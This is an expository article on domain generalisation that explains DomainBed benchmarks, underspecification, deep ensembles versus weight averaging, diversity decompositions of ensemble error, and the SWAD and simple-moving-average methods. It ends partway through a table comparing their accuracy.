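# Ensembles of averaged models in domain generalisation, and why ensembles can disagree without generalising better

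## Domain generalisation and two ways of combining models

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a model on several kinds of data so that it works on a kind it has never met. The usual small example is PACS, a set of 9,991 pictures of seven sorts of thing, dogs and horses among them, in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. A researcher trains a network on the photographs, art and cartoons, then asks it to name what the sketches show. Each style is a *domain*. Pictures in the three training styles are *in-domain* data and the sketches are *out-of-domain* data, which many papers call out-of-distribution or OOD. No sketch may enter training, with or without its label. (In the neighbouring problem of unsupervised domain adaptation, unlabelled sketches would be available.)

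The simplest way to train for this is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means pooling all the training pictures, regardless of domain, and adjusting the network to minimise its average loss on them.

For each picture, the network outputs one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each and dividing by the total. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for dog, horse and giraffe become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Cross-entropy, also called negative log-likelihood, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right class. In this example it is 0.41 if the picture shows a dog and 2.41 if it shows a giraffe. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the ideal answer (1 for the right class, 0 for the rest), which gives 0.18 for the dog and 1.33 for the giraffe. The Brier score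 cannot exceed 2, but cross-entropy grows without limit as the probability given to the right class nears zero, so a few very confident mistakes can dominate it. Accuracy measures only how often the most probable class is right.

### DomainBed and the strength of plain training

By 2020 dozens of methods claimed to beat ERM at this task, but their inventors had used different networks, different image augmentations and different ways of picking the final model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a common test suite, DomainBed, to compare them on equal terms. The procedure is to hide one domain of a dataset, train on the others, measure accuracy on the hidden one, and repeat until every domain has had its turn. The dataset's score is the mean over those turns. The first release held seven datasets, two of them made from handwritten digits. Later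 papers usually report the other five:

| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes | ERM accuracy out of domain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | art, cartoon, photo, sketch | 9,991 | 7 | 85.7 |
| VLCS | four photo collections | 10,729 | 5 | 77.4 |
| OfficeHome | art, clipart, product, real | 15,588 | 65 | 67.5 |
| TerraIncognita | camera traps at four locations | 24,788 | 10 | 47.2 |
| DomainNet | clipart, infograph, painting, quickdraw, real, sketch | 586,575 | 345 | 41.2 |

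Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz obtained these ERM figures by further training a ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on the photo collection ImageNet. The figures are averages, and accuracy can vary widely depending on which domain is held out. On PACS, the same method scored 97.8% with photographs held out and 79.1% with sketches.

Researchers also have to choose the learning rate, the amount of regularisation and when to stop training. They would normally compare accuracy on held-out data that resemble the test data, but in domain generalisation they have none. The usual DomainBed rule, *training-domain validation*, is to set aside a fifth of each training domain, pool those pieces, and keep the model that does best on the pool. This relies on the hidden domain resembling the training domains, which is in doubt. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz instead selected models using data from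 the hidden domain, ERM's average accuracy over the seven datasets rose from 67.0% to 68.9%, but they did not accept this "oracle" selection as valid benchmarking.

No specialised method produced as large a gain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine algorithms, including ERM, using twenty random settings for each algorithm and hidden domain. They ran the full experiment three times, training 45,900 networks in all. Under training-domain validation, the best rival was CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features across domains. It averaged 67.2%, against 67.0% for ERM. No method beat ERM by more than one point under any selection rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attributed ERM's strength to a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning, and acknowledged that its rivals might improve with similar care.

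The claim that nothing beats ERM is out of date. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) reports 73.0% for its new method on four of the datasets, against 68.9% for ERM. But some of that margin may not come from the method, because old baselines can be too low and the paper's ERM row is identical to the one in *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021). For TerraIncognita, *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists published scores of 46.1% for ERM and 56.4% for a variant called IB-ERM, but reports 49.0% and 50.3% after rerunning both, which reduces IB-ERM's lead from 10.3 points to 1.3.

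Architecture accounts for another part of the improvement. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports 90.9% on PACS, compared with 86.2% for ERM on the same pretrained transformer. But ERM with the added mixture-of-experts layer already reaches 89.1% without the paper's special training terms.

Pretraining may matter most. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, sorted test images by how well a pretrained image-and-text model already matched each image to its label. After further training on the source domains, accuracy was close to perfect on the best-matched images and could be almost zero on the worst-matched. Every method they tested did poorly on the badly matched images. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025),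 a plain linear classifier on features from one large pretrained model averages 98.6% on PACS, so this benchmark leaves such models little room to improve.

Results outside still images are similar but less consistent. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on video, audio, text and machine-vibration data and concluded that specialised methods offer only marginal gains over ERM. "Marginal" slightly understates the gains they report. The best method gained about five points on kitchen videos and eight on motor faults, though under one on sentiment analysis. But the best method varied by task. The one with the highest accuracy on kitchen videos, averaged over four combinations of picture, sound and motion data, came last on motor faults, below ERM.

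SWAD does little more than average the weights a network passes through in ordinary training. In Yeom and colleagues' table, it scores 72.0%, one point below the newest method and three above ERM.

### Underspecification

Networks that perform similarly on in-domain data can behave differently on other domains. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline *underspecified* when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The data don't determine which predictor the pipeline returns, so the result depends on something as arbitrary as the random seed.

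To show this, they trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet, varying only the random seed. The networks' mean accuracy on ordinary ImageNet test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated copies of the same images, the mean fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on the clean images barely predicted accuracy on the corrupted ones, so choosing the network with the best validation score would not have been a good way to find the most robust one.

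The same networks also disagreed more on unfamiliar pictures. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, pairs of networks gave different answers for 51% of images on average, compared with about 25% for ImageNet pictures of the same classes. Yet their accuracies on ObjectNet were almost identical, averaging 25.9% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Each network was wrong on about three pictures out of four, so some of the disagreement may be between different wrong answers.

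In a subtler case, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, again varying only the random initialisation of the final training stage. They compared two of the ten for calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The two networks' calibration was similar on the four camera types present in training but diverged on a fifth, new type.

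### Averaging predictions and averaging weights

A single training run produces one of these equally good candidates at random. Training several networks and combining them makes the result depend less on chance, and there are two simple ways to do this.

```
Averaging predictions
  picture -> network 1 -> prediction 1 \
  picture -> network 2 -> prediction 2  > average -> answer
  picture -> network 3 -> prediction 3 /

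Averaging weights
  weights 1, weights 2, weights 3 -> average -> one network
  picture -> that one network -> answer
```

Write f(x; θ) for the logits that a network with weights θ produces for picture x, and let θ₁ to θ_M be the weights of M trained networks, the *members*. Averaging predictions means computing

(1/M) · [f(x; θ₁) + … + f(x; θ_M)],

and the result is a *deep ensemble* if the members come from independent training runs. Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble of Averages*, average logits in this way and apply the softmax afterwards; one can also average the probabilities. *Weight averaging* moves the average inside the network:

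f(x; (θ₁ + … + θ_M)/M).

The two formulas give the same logits for a linear model, but generally not for a network with several layers, because the layers multiply one another. For example, a toy network with two weights that computes f(x) = b·a·x returns x both when a = b = 1 and when a = b = −1. Averaging the two predictions gives x, but averaging the weights gives a = b = 0, and the resulting network returns zero for every input. Averaging predictions is therefore possible for any set of members, while averaging weights requires members with the same architecture and compatible weights.

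An ensemble of M networks has to store all M and run each new picture through every one, while a weight average is a single network that needs no more storage or computation than one member. Teterwak and colleagues say that so many recent methods average weights because ensembles are slow at prediction time. The advantage is smaller in training. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) compares both approaches using 18 networks from a hyperparameter search, and describes both as better than ERM but dependent on training many models. Weight averaging avoids this requirement only when the weights come from successive points in a single run, as they do in SWAD. The two approaches can also be combined, as Arpit and colleagues do in their "ensemble of averages".

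### Two kinds of shift

How much these methods can help depends on how the test data differ from the training data. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of change by looking at features that do not determine the label, such as drawing style or background colour.

*Diversity shift* arises from features that occur in one set of data and not in the other. The sketches in PACS are an example: a horse is still a horse, but bare pencil lines on white paper were absent from the training pictures. If p(z) and q(z) are the probabilities of feature value z in training and test, and S is the set of values that occur in only one of the two, the amount of diversity shift is

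½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz.

*Correlation shift* arises from features that occur in both but go with different labels. Ye and colleagues measure it over the set T of shared values as

½ ∫_T √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz,

where the square root keeps features that are rare in either set from counting for much. Both quantities lie between 0 and 1.

Colored MNIST, one of the two digit datasets in DomainBed, was built to have correlation shift. It has two classes, and the shape of the digit indicates the right one about three times in four. Colour is a more reliable cue than shape in two of the domains, but in the third its relation to the class reverses. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ERM, trained on the first two domains and tested on the third, scored 10.0%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because the network had learned to classify by colour. The eight other methods scored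 between 10.0% and 10.5%. Training-domain validation could not have revealed the problem, since classifying by colour also works best on the validation data. With oracle selection, invariant risk minimisation, a method designed for such cases, reached 65.2%, against 30.0% for ERM. Averaging helps little here if every member has learned the same misleading cue.

Most evidence on combining models comes from the other kind of shift, diversity shift, which Ye and colleagues classify as dominant in PACS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita. They found that most algorithms could beat ERM on at most one of the two kinds, so a good DomainBed average is little evidence that a method can handle reversed cues. Diversity shift is close to what statisticians call covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of labels for a given input does not. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) treats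 diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift. Diversity shift is unrelated to *predictive diversity*, the extent to which the members of an ensemble give different predictions for the same input.

An ensemble depends on predictive diversity. Its members must make different predictions for the mistakes of some to offset the mistakes of others. If all M members gave identical predictions, averaging them would produce the same prediction with M times the compute. Underspecification makes members differ without any extra effort, and they differ more on unfamiliar data, where help is most needed. But adding more disagreement, by training members to disagree or by selecting those that do, often fails to make the ensemble any better on a new domain.

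## How disagreement enters the error of an ensemble

An ensemble gains from its members' disagreement, and for squared error one can calculate exactly how much. Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994), did so for networks that predict a number. Let q₁ to q_M be the members' predictions for one input, q̄ their mean and y the right answer. Each member's error is the sum of its distance from the mean and the mean's distance from the answer:

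qᵢ − y = (qᵢ − q̄) + (q̄ − y).

Now square both sides and average over the members. The cross term drops out, because deviations from a mean add up to zero, and what remains can be rearranged as

(q̄ − y)² = (1/M) Σ (qᵢ − y)² − (1/M) Σ (qᵢ − q̄)².

The ensemble's squared error is the average squared error of its members minus their spread, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the *ambiguity*. Suppose the answer is 10 and two members predict 8 and 14. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. Both predictions are 3 away from their mean of 11, so the spread is 3² = 9 and the ensemble's squared error is 10 − 9 = 1.

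Since the spread cannot be negative, an ensemble's squared error is never higher than the average squared error of its members, but it can easily be higher than that of its best member. If the target is 10, averaging a prediction of 10.5 with one of 14 gives 12.25, which raises the squared error from the better model's 0.25 to about 5.1. The identity still holds, because the members' average error of 8.1 minus the spread of 3.1 equals the ensemble's error, up to rounding.

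The spread is calculated from the members' predictions alone, so it can be measured on unlabelled data. It is also a lower bound on the members' average error, because the ensemble's error equals that average minus the spread and cannot be negative. Strong disagreement therefore proves that the members are making large errors on average, but weak disagreement doesn't show that their errors are small, since they may all be making the same mistake.

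Krogh and Vedelsby wanted the networks in an ensemble to disagree more "while not increasing individual generalization errors", which is hard to achieve. They produced disagreement by holding back different training examples from each of five small networks, but this also left each network with fewer examples to learn from. On a toy curve-fitting task, holding back 40 of the 200 examples gave the same ensemble error as holding back none, and other set-ups gave almost any result. They also considered weighted averages, and found that the best weight for a network can be zero if it generalises badly or its predictions are too similar to the others'.

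The condition nearly holds when the available models are about equally good. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, combined forecasts from five language models on 113 yes-or-no questions about future events. The models' individual scores were within a few points of one another. The researchers tried all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the models, with at most three from any one. Grok 4 was only the third-best forecaster, yet leaving it out of the best team lowered the score most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where a constant forecast of 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, whose forecasts were similar, lowered the score by less than 0.1. The researchers chose and scored the team on the same questions, so these figures may overstate its performance.

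### The Jensen gap

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, not squared error, but a similar guarantee holds. Cross-entropy, the Brier score and squared error are all convex functions of the prediction. By Jensen's inequality, a convex function's value at an average is at most the average of its values. If ℓ is the loss and f̄ the average of the members' predictions f₁ to f_M, then

Jensen gap = (1/M) Σ ℓ(fᵢ, y) − ℓ(f̄, y) ≥ 0.

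The ensemble's loss is thus the mean loss of its members minus the Jensen gap. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan et al., 2023) uses this gap as its measure of predictive diversity. For squared error, the gap is the ambiguity. For the Brier score, it is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes (Abe, Buchanan et al., 2022, *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*).

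With cross-entropy, the gap depends only on the probability that each member gives to the right class. If two members each give it 0.9, both have a loss of 0.105, and so does their ensemble, so the gap is zero. If they instead disagree and give it 0.99 and 0.5, their losses are 0.010 and 0.693, with a mean of 0.352. The averaged probability is 0.745, for an ensemble loss of 0.294 and a gap of 0.057. The ensemble's loss is nearly three times that of the pair that agreed, because the mean member loss rose by 0.246, which is more than the gap did.

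Abe and colleagues plot this trade-off with the gap on the horizontal axis and mean member loss on the vertical. Ensembles with the same ensemble loss lie on the same diagonal. A training method that adds 0.1 to both the gap and the mean member loss moves an ensemble along its diagonal, leaving its loss unchanged. The method lowers the ensemble's loss only if it adds more to the gap than to the mean member loss.

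The cross-entropy gap also leaves out some disagreement that affects accuracy. Suppose two members classify a picture of a dog and both give "dog" a probability of 0.4. One gives the remaining 0.6 to "horse" and the other gives it to "giraffe", so both are wrong. Their average is 0.4 for "dog" and 0.3 for each of the others, so the ensemble is right. The cross-entropy gap is zero because both members and the ensemble give "dog" the same probability, while the Brier gap is 0.18.

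### Averaging logits or probabilities

The squared-error identity is useful partly because its spread term needs no labels. For cross-entropy, whether the same is true depends on how one averages. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, showed that an identity of this kind holds exactly when one averages the members' logits and then applies the softmax. This gives class c the probability

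q̄(c) = [q₁(c) · … · q_M(c)]^(1/M) / Z,

which is a normalised geometric mean: Z is the sum of the bracketed terms, each raised to the power 1/M, over all classes. Taking minus the logarithm for the right class y gives

−ln q̄(y) = (1/M) Σ [−ln qᵢ(y)] − (−ln Z).

The last term, −ln Z, is never negative and does not contain y. It equals the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the ensemble's prediction to each member's, (1/M) Σ K(q̄‖qᵢ), where K(p‖q) = Σ_c p(c) ln[p(c)/q(c)]. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so this term measures disagreement among the members, as the spread does for squared error.

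If one averages probabilities instead, the ensemble's loss is still at most the mean member loss, but the size of the gain depends on which class is right. Two members and two classes are enough to show the difference. Let one member give the classes 0.99 and 0.01, and the other 0.5 and 0.5:

| Members' probabilities for the right class | Mean member loss | Loss, probabilities averaged | Gap | Loss, logits averaged | Gap |
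|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.352 | 0.294 | 0.057 | 0.096 | 0.256 |
| 0.01 and 0.5 | 2.649 | 1.366 | 1.283 | 2.393 | 0.256 |

The two rows have the same predictions but different right answers. With averaged logits, the gap is 0.256 in both rows, so one could compute it without knowing the right answer. With averaged probabilities, it is 0.057 in one row and 1.283 in the other.

The table also shows that neither method is always better. Averaging logits gives a confident member more influence, which helps when that member is right and hurts when it is wrong. In the first row, averaging logits brings the loss slightly below the 0.105 of the two members that agreed on 0.9. But disagreement doesn't always lower the loss. If the less confident member gave the right class 0.3 instead of 0.5, the loss with averaged logits would be 0.143.

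Arpit and colleagues average logits in their ensembles of averages, so the exact identity applies to those ensembles. Most other deep ensembles average probabilities. Aitchison and colleagues also average probabilities and score forecasts with a logarithmic rule, but they cite the general identity as if it covered their case. Their ensembles beat the average member, but how much they beat it by depends on the outcomes as well as on the disagreement.

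### Errors that the members share

These identities describe a fixed set of trained members, so they don't show how much error would remain if more were added. To work that out, we can consider repeating the same training procedure many times with new random seeds and, where possible, new training data. For a given input, the predictions scatter around an average. The *bias* is the distance between that average and the right answer, and the *variance* is the mean squared distance of a single run's prediction from the average. If the labels contain no noise, one network's expected squared error is bias² plus variance.

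Averaging M such networks leaves the bias as it was. The variance of their mean is the sum of M² products of deviations, divided by M². In M of these products a member's deviation multiplies itself, and in the other M(M − 1) it multiplies another member's. The expected error of the ensemble is therefore

bias² + (1/M) · variance + ((M − 1)/M) · covariance,

where the covariance is the expected product of two different members' deviations. Ueda and Nakano published this formula in 1996.

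Suppose the variance is 1 and the squared bias is 4, so that a single network has an expected error of 5. Six networks whose deviations have a correlation of 0.8 reduce it to 4.83, and an unlimited number would reach only 4.8. At a correlation of 0.2, six networks reach 4.33. The lowest correlation that all pairs of six networks can share is −0.2, at which their deviations cancel completely and the error is 4. These networks can't go lower, because they all share the bias.

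This formula agrees with the ambiguity identity. The expected ambiguity is (M − 1)/M times the difference between variance and covariance, which is 0.17 at a correlation of 0.8 and 0.67 at 0.2. These values equal the reductions in error from 5. The ambiguity therefore measures how much the ensemble reduces the error, but not how much error remains.

Wood and colleagues estimated such quantities on California house prices, using ensembles of 30 decision trees, each trained on a random resample of the data (a method called *bagging*). With trees of unlimited depth, the mean squared error was 0.30, of which about 0.28 was average bias, which they define as already squared. Disagreement had cancelled nearly all of the variance, so adding more trees could hardly reduce the error.

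*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2022) applies the formula to members trained on source domains and tested on a new one. For averaged weights, the paper adds a term for the distance between the members' weights. In its analysis, correlation shift raises the bias. Members that fit the source labels perfectly are all wrong wherever the new domain labels the same inputs differently. This is why averaging fails on Colored MNIST, where the new domain reverses the colour cue.

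Diversity shift raises the variance, which averaging can reduce. The training data constrain a network's predictions less on inputs far from them, so separately trained networks make more varied predictions there. Ramé and colleagues prove this only for very wide networks and for training examples with little similarity to one another. They also find that inputs outside the range of the training data can add to the bias. A set of networks trained on photographs and paintings may therefore disagree about a sketch and still share a large error.

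Ensemble members trained by different procedures can have different biases, which may cancel when averaged. If one type of model predicts 2 too high on average and another 2 too low, the average of the two has no bias. Wood and colleagues include this case in their theory. Copies of one architecture that differ only in their random seeds, however, have the same bias by definition, so averaging them does not reduce it.

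The method of averaging matters for classifiers too. In *Ensembling over Classifiers*, Gupta, Smith and colleagues (2022) proved that averaging either logits or probabilities never increases the variance. Averaging logits leaves the bias unchanged, while averaging probabilities can raise or lower it. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs, averaging probabilities lowered the bias. The variance fell about equally under both methods, so averaging probabilities gave the lower cross-entropy. Those test pictures were in-domain, and the theory does not guarantee that the bias would also fall on a new domain.

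### Majority votes

The guarantees above depend on a convex loss. Accuracy is not one, and an ensemble that decides by majority vote can be less accurate than every one of its members. Consider three classifiers that choose between two classes on ten items. Each is right on six of them. The table shows four ways in which their correct answers could overlap:

| Items on which 3 / 2 / 1 / 0 members are right | Pairwise disagreement | Accuracy of the vote (%) |
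|---|---|---|
| 6 / 0 / 0 / 4 | 0 | 60 |
| 4 / 0 / 6 / 0 | 0.4 | 40 |
| 2 / 6 / 0 / 2 | 0.4 | 80 |
| 0 / 9 / 0 / 1 | 0.6 | 90 |

Pairwise disagreement here is the share of items on which two members give different answers, averaged over the three pairs. If the members are identical, their majority vote is right on 60% of items. Disagreement of 0.4 can raise that accuracy to 80% if exactly two members are right whenever they disagree, since two correct votes are enough and a third would add nothing. It can also lower accuracy to 40% if only one member is right each time, because the other two outvote it. Three members with independent mistakes would have an average disagreement of 0.48 and reach only 64.8% accuracy.

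For two classes, the change in accuracy follows an exact rule, which Wood and colleagues restate from earlier work. On each item, the ensemble's error equals the members' average error minus the share of members that dissent from the majority if the majority is right ("good" diversity), or plus that share if the majority is wrong ("bad" diversity). In the 40% case, one member in three dissents from a wrong majority on six of the ten items, which adds 0.2 to the average error of 0.4. In the 80% case, one in three dissents from a right majority on six items, which subtracts 0.2.

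Someone without the labels cannot tell these two cases apart. Wood and colleagues proved that, for accuracy, the gain over the average member depends on the labels however the predictions are combined. Labels are missing in a new domain, so disagreement among voters there is poor evidence that the vote is any better than its members.

### Measures of diversity

Researchers have proposed dozens of measures of predictive diversity, and results for one may not hold for another. *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) compares ten that use only whether each member is right or wrong. The table below gives the most common of these and some measures that use the members' probabilities. For a pair of members, a is the share of items that both get right, d is the share that both get wrong, and b and c are the shares that only one gets right.

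| Measure | Calculation | More diverse when |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | b + c | higher |
| Double fault | d | lower |
| Q statistic | (ad − bc) / (ad + bc) | lower |
| Correlation of correctness | (ad − bc) / √[(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)] | lower |
| Kappa (agreement beyond chance) | 1 − average disagreement / [2p(1 − p)], where p is the members' mean accuracy | lower |
| Variance | variance of the members' probabilities, summed over classes | higher |
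| Jensen–Shannon divergence | entropy of the averaged prediction minus the members' average entropy | higher |
| Jensen gap | mean member loss minus ensemble loss | higher |

The entropy of a prediction, −Σ_c p(c) ln p(c), is zero when all the probability is on one class and highest when every class is equally probable. Measures based on right and wrong answers generally need labels, while variance and Jensen–Shannon divergence do not. With more than two classes, Kuncheva and Whitaker's "disagreement" leaves out pairs of different wrong answers. D'Amour and colleagues counted such pairs on ObjectNet, so their figure is not comparable with this measure.

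Measures that compare members two at a time can also fail to distinguish an accurate vote from an inaccurate one. If the six contested items in the voting example are divided evenly among the members in both the 40% and the 80% case, then in every pair both members are right on four items, both are wrong on two, and they disagree on four. The two ensembles therefore have the same disagreement, double fault, Q, correlation and kappa, though one vote is twice as accurate as the other. Wood and colleagues suspect that pairwise measures are limited in principle, because the diversity terms in their identities compare each member with the whole ensemble.

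Measures that consider all members at once can fail too. Kuncheva and Whitaker describe three classifiers, two always right and one always wrong. A measure based on how evenly the votes split takes its maximum value of 1, and the majority vote is always right. If two are always wrong and one is always right, the measure is still 1, but the majority vote is always wrong.

Kuncheva and Whitaker's experiments led them to doubt that diversity measures help much in building real ensembles. *A Diversity-Aware Model for Majority Vote Ensemble Accuracy* disputes the earlier finding that the measures have no clear link to the accuracy of a vote. How closely diversity tracks accuracy may depend partly on what differs between the ensembles being compared. Wood and colleagues plotted the diversity term for cross-entropy against the ensemble's gain in accuracy over its average member. The squared correlation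 was above 0.99 for both small neural networks and decision trees when they varied only the number of members. It fell to about 0.59 when they fixed the number at ten trees and varied the trees' depth, because this also changed the members' own bias and variance.

The same caution applies to comparing models of different sizes. On handwritten digits, Wood and colleagues built ensembles from networks with 20 hidden units and from networks with 100. The small networks were more diverse, and within each group more diversity came with a larger gain from ensembling. But the ensembles of large networks had the lower loss because their members were much better individually.

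## Averaging the weights of a single training run

A network's accuracy on a new domain varies within a training run as well as between runs. Arpit and colleagues showed this on TerraIncognita's four locations (L100, L38, L43 and L46). They trained ResNet-50s on three locations for 5,000 steps, each adjusting the weights using one small batch of pictures, and measured accuracy every 300 steps. When L38 was left out of training, accuracy on validation pictures from the other three locations was steady, but accuracy on L38 swung widely from one check to the next.

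These swings undermine early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint (the saved weights) with the highest validation accuracy. Arpit and colleagues ranked each run's checkpoints by validation accuracy and by accuracy on the hidden location. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The average correlation was between 0.03 and 0.30 at each of the four locations, so early stopping was little better than picking a checkpoint at random.

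A more extreme case occurs in fast adversarial training, which trains a network against a quick, one-step attack so that it resists malicious changes to its inputs. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports that resistance to stronger attacks can collapse to almost nothing partway through a run, while the training loss hardly changes. A running average of the weights stays robust throughout. An attack is not a new domain, but here too averaging protects against a change that can't be detected from the training data.

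### From stochastic weight averaging to SWAD

Each training step uses a different batch, so the weights keep jittering even when the network has stopped improving. Averaging them cancels some of the jitter. Polyak–Ruppert averaging, a method from around 1990, takes the mean of the weights from the first step onwards. *Tail averaging* starts later, which keeps poor early weights out of the mean. In 2018 Izmailov and colleagues adapted the idea to deep networks as *stochastic weight averaging* (SWA). They trained a network as usual, then continued with a learning rate that either stayed high or repeatedly rose and fell, so that the weights kept moving. They saved the weights every few epochs (passes through the training data) and averaged the saved copies at the end.

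Cha and colleagues saw two obstacles to using SWA for domain generalisation. SWA usually averages fewer than ten sets of weights, which they considered too few for a network with 23 million parameters. Networks also soon overfit small datasets, so the late weights that SWA collects may be poor. On PACS, where an epoch is 83 steps, ERM reached its best validation accuracy less than six epochs into a 5,000-step run.

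SWAD (stochastic weight averaging densely) averages the weights from every training step within a window, and uses the validation loss to decide where the window starts and ends. It usually checks that loss every 100 steps. The window starts at the first check that is followed by two checks with no lower loss. It ends at the first of six successive checks with losses more than 30% above the loss at the start, or at the end of training if that never happens.

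Suppose the validation losses at steps 100, 200, 300 and 400 are 0.50, 0.40, 0.43 and 0.41. The window starts at step 200, because neither of the next two losses is lower. The threshold for overfitting is 1.3 × 0.40 = 0.52. If the loss is above this threshold at every check from step 2,000 to step 2,500, the window ends at step 2,000 and SWAD returns the mean of about 1,800 sets of weights.

SWAD has three hyperparameters that ordinary training lacks: the number of checks that determine when averaging starts (three), the number that determine when it ends (six) and the tolerance (1.3, or 1.2 on VLCS). Cha and colleagues chose these values using validation data from the training domains.

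An ablation tested which parts of the method mattered. The full version averaged 83.0% accuracy on hidden domains across PACS and VLCS. Taking weights only every 100 steps reduced this to 82.2%. Averaging through to the end of training, instead of searching for an end point, reduced it to 82.4%, with no change on PACS and a loss of 1.3 points on VLCS. Averaging every step helped little when the window was late and short. With a fixed window over the last 1,000 of 5,000 steps, accuracy was 81.7%, compared with 81.6% for SWA with a constant learning rate over the same window.

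A test of exponential averaging also suggests that long averaging windows help. This method gives recent weights more influence, and at the decay rate Cha and colleagues used, most of the average comes from the last few hundred steps. On PACS it scored 85.5%, compared with 85.3% for ERM and 87.1% for SWAD.

### The simple moving average

Arpit and colleagues removed the search for a window altogether. Their simple moving average (SMA) starts at a fixed early step t₀ and continues to the end of training. If θ_t denotes the weights of the network in training (the *online* model) at step t, the averaged weights are θ̂_t = θ_t up to step t₀, and afterwards

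θ̂_t = (t − t₀)/(t − t₀ + 1) · θ̂_{t−1} + 1/(t − t₀ + 1) · θ_t.

The table follows a single weight for three updates after t₀ = 100:

| Step | Online weight | Share of previous average | Share of online weight | Averaged weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | – | – | 2.0 |
| 101 | 2.6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.3 |
| 102 | 2.0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2.2 |
| 103 | 3.0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.4 |

The last value, 2.4, is the plain mean of the four online weights. The formula gives the same result as storing every set of weights and averaging them at the end, but needs only one extra copy of the weights in memory. Training never uses the average, so averaging doesn't change how the online model learns.

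To choose t₀, Arpit and colleagues tried seven values from 0 to 8,000 in runs of 10,000 steps on PACS and TerraIncognita. Later starts gave lower accuracy on the hidden domains, except that starting at 0 was slightly worse than starting at 100, probably because the loss is still high at first. They therefore used 100 from then on. Averaging every step, every tenth or every hundredth made little difference, but averaging only every thousandth lowered accuracy on TerraIncognita.

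The paper describes the method as free of hyperparameters in practice. That is fair for users, but t₀ = 100 was chosen by accuracy on the hidden domains, which is a form of oracle selection. The advantage is probably small, since the curve is fairly flat near the start and the same value worked on three other datasets. It matters more that the network starts from pre-trained weights, because a randomly initialised network would still be nearly useless after 100 steps.

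Even a pre-trained network has not yet fitted its new training data when averaging starts, as Ramé and colleagues point out, so the average includes some underfitted weights. It is unclear why these don't do more harm. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026) offers a possible reason: the layers nearest the input become robust to image corruption early in training and later lose some of this robustness. An average that starts early could retain some of it. But the paper deals mainly with low-level corruption such as noise, and warns that other shifts may work differently.

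### Choosing a checkpoint

SWAD measures the validation loss of the online model to set its window. Arpit and colleagues instead measure the validation accuracy of the averaged model and keep the average that scores best. This makes early stopping far more reliable on TerraIncognita, as the rank correlations show (means over runs, with standard errors):

| Hidden location | Online model | Averaged model |
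|---|---|---|
| L100 | 0.21 ± 0.07 | 0.90 ± 0.05 |
| L38 | 0.12 ± 0.13 | 0.83 ± 0.05 |
| L43 | 0.30 ± 0.06 | 0.67 ± 0.18 |
| L46 | 0.03 ± 0.11 | 0.52 ± 0.14 |

Averaging raised the correlation for 19 of the 22 hidden domains in the five datasets. The three exceptions were photographs in PACS and two of the photo collections in VLCS. For PACS photographs, the correlation fell from 0.09 to −0.38, so the checkpoints that did better on validation data tended to do worse on the hidden domain. On DomainNet, the averaged model had a correlation of 1 for all six domains. Two accuracies that both rise throughout a run always rank its checkpoints identically, so this result is less impressive than it sounds.

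All these correlations compare checkpoints within a run. Arpit and colleagues also compared separate runs at the same step, on PACS and TerraIncognita, and found that validation accuracy was a poor way to rank them, with or without averaging, so a researcher with six averaged models still has no reliable way to tell which will do best on a new domain. Averaging reduces the differences between runs but does not eliminate them.

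### Accuracy and cost

SMA and SWAD are about equally accurate. The table gives their accuracy on hidden domains (%), each with the ERM result that the same researchers obtained:

| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (Arpit and colleagues) | 84.4 | 77.1 | 66.6 | 48.3 | 43.6 | 64.0 |
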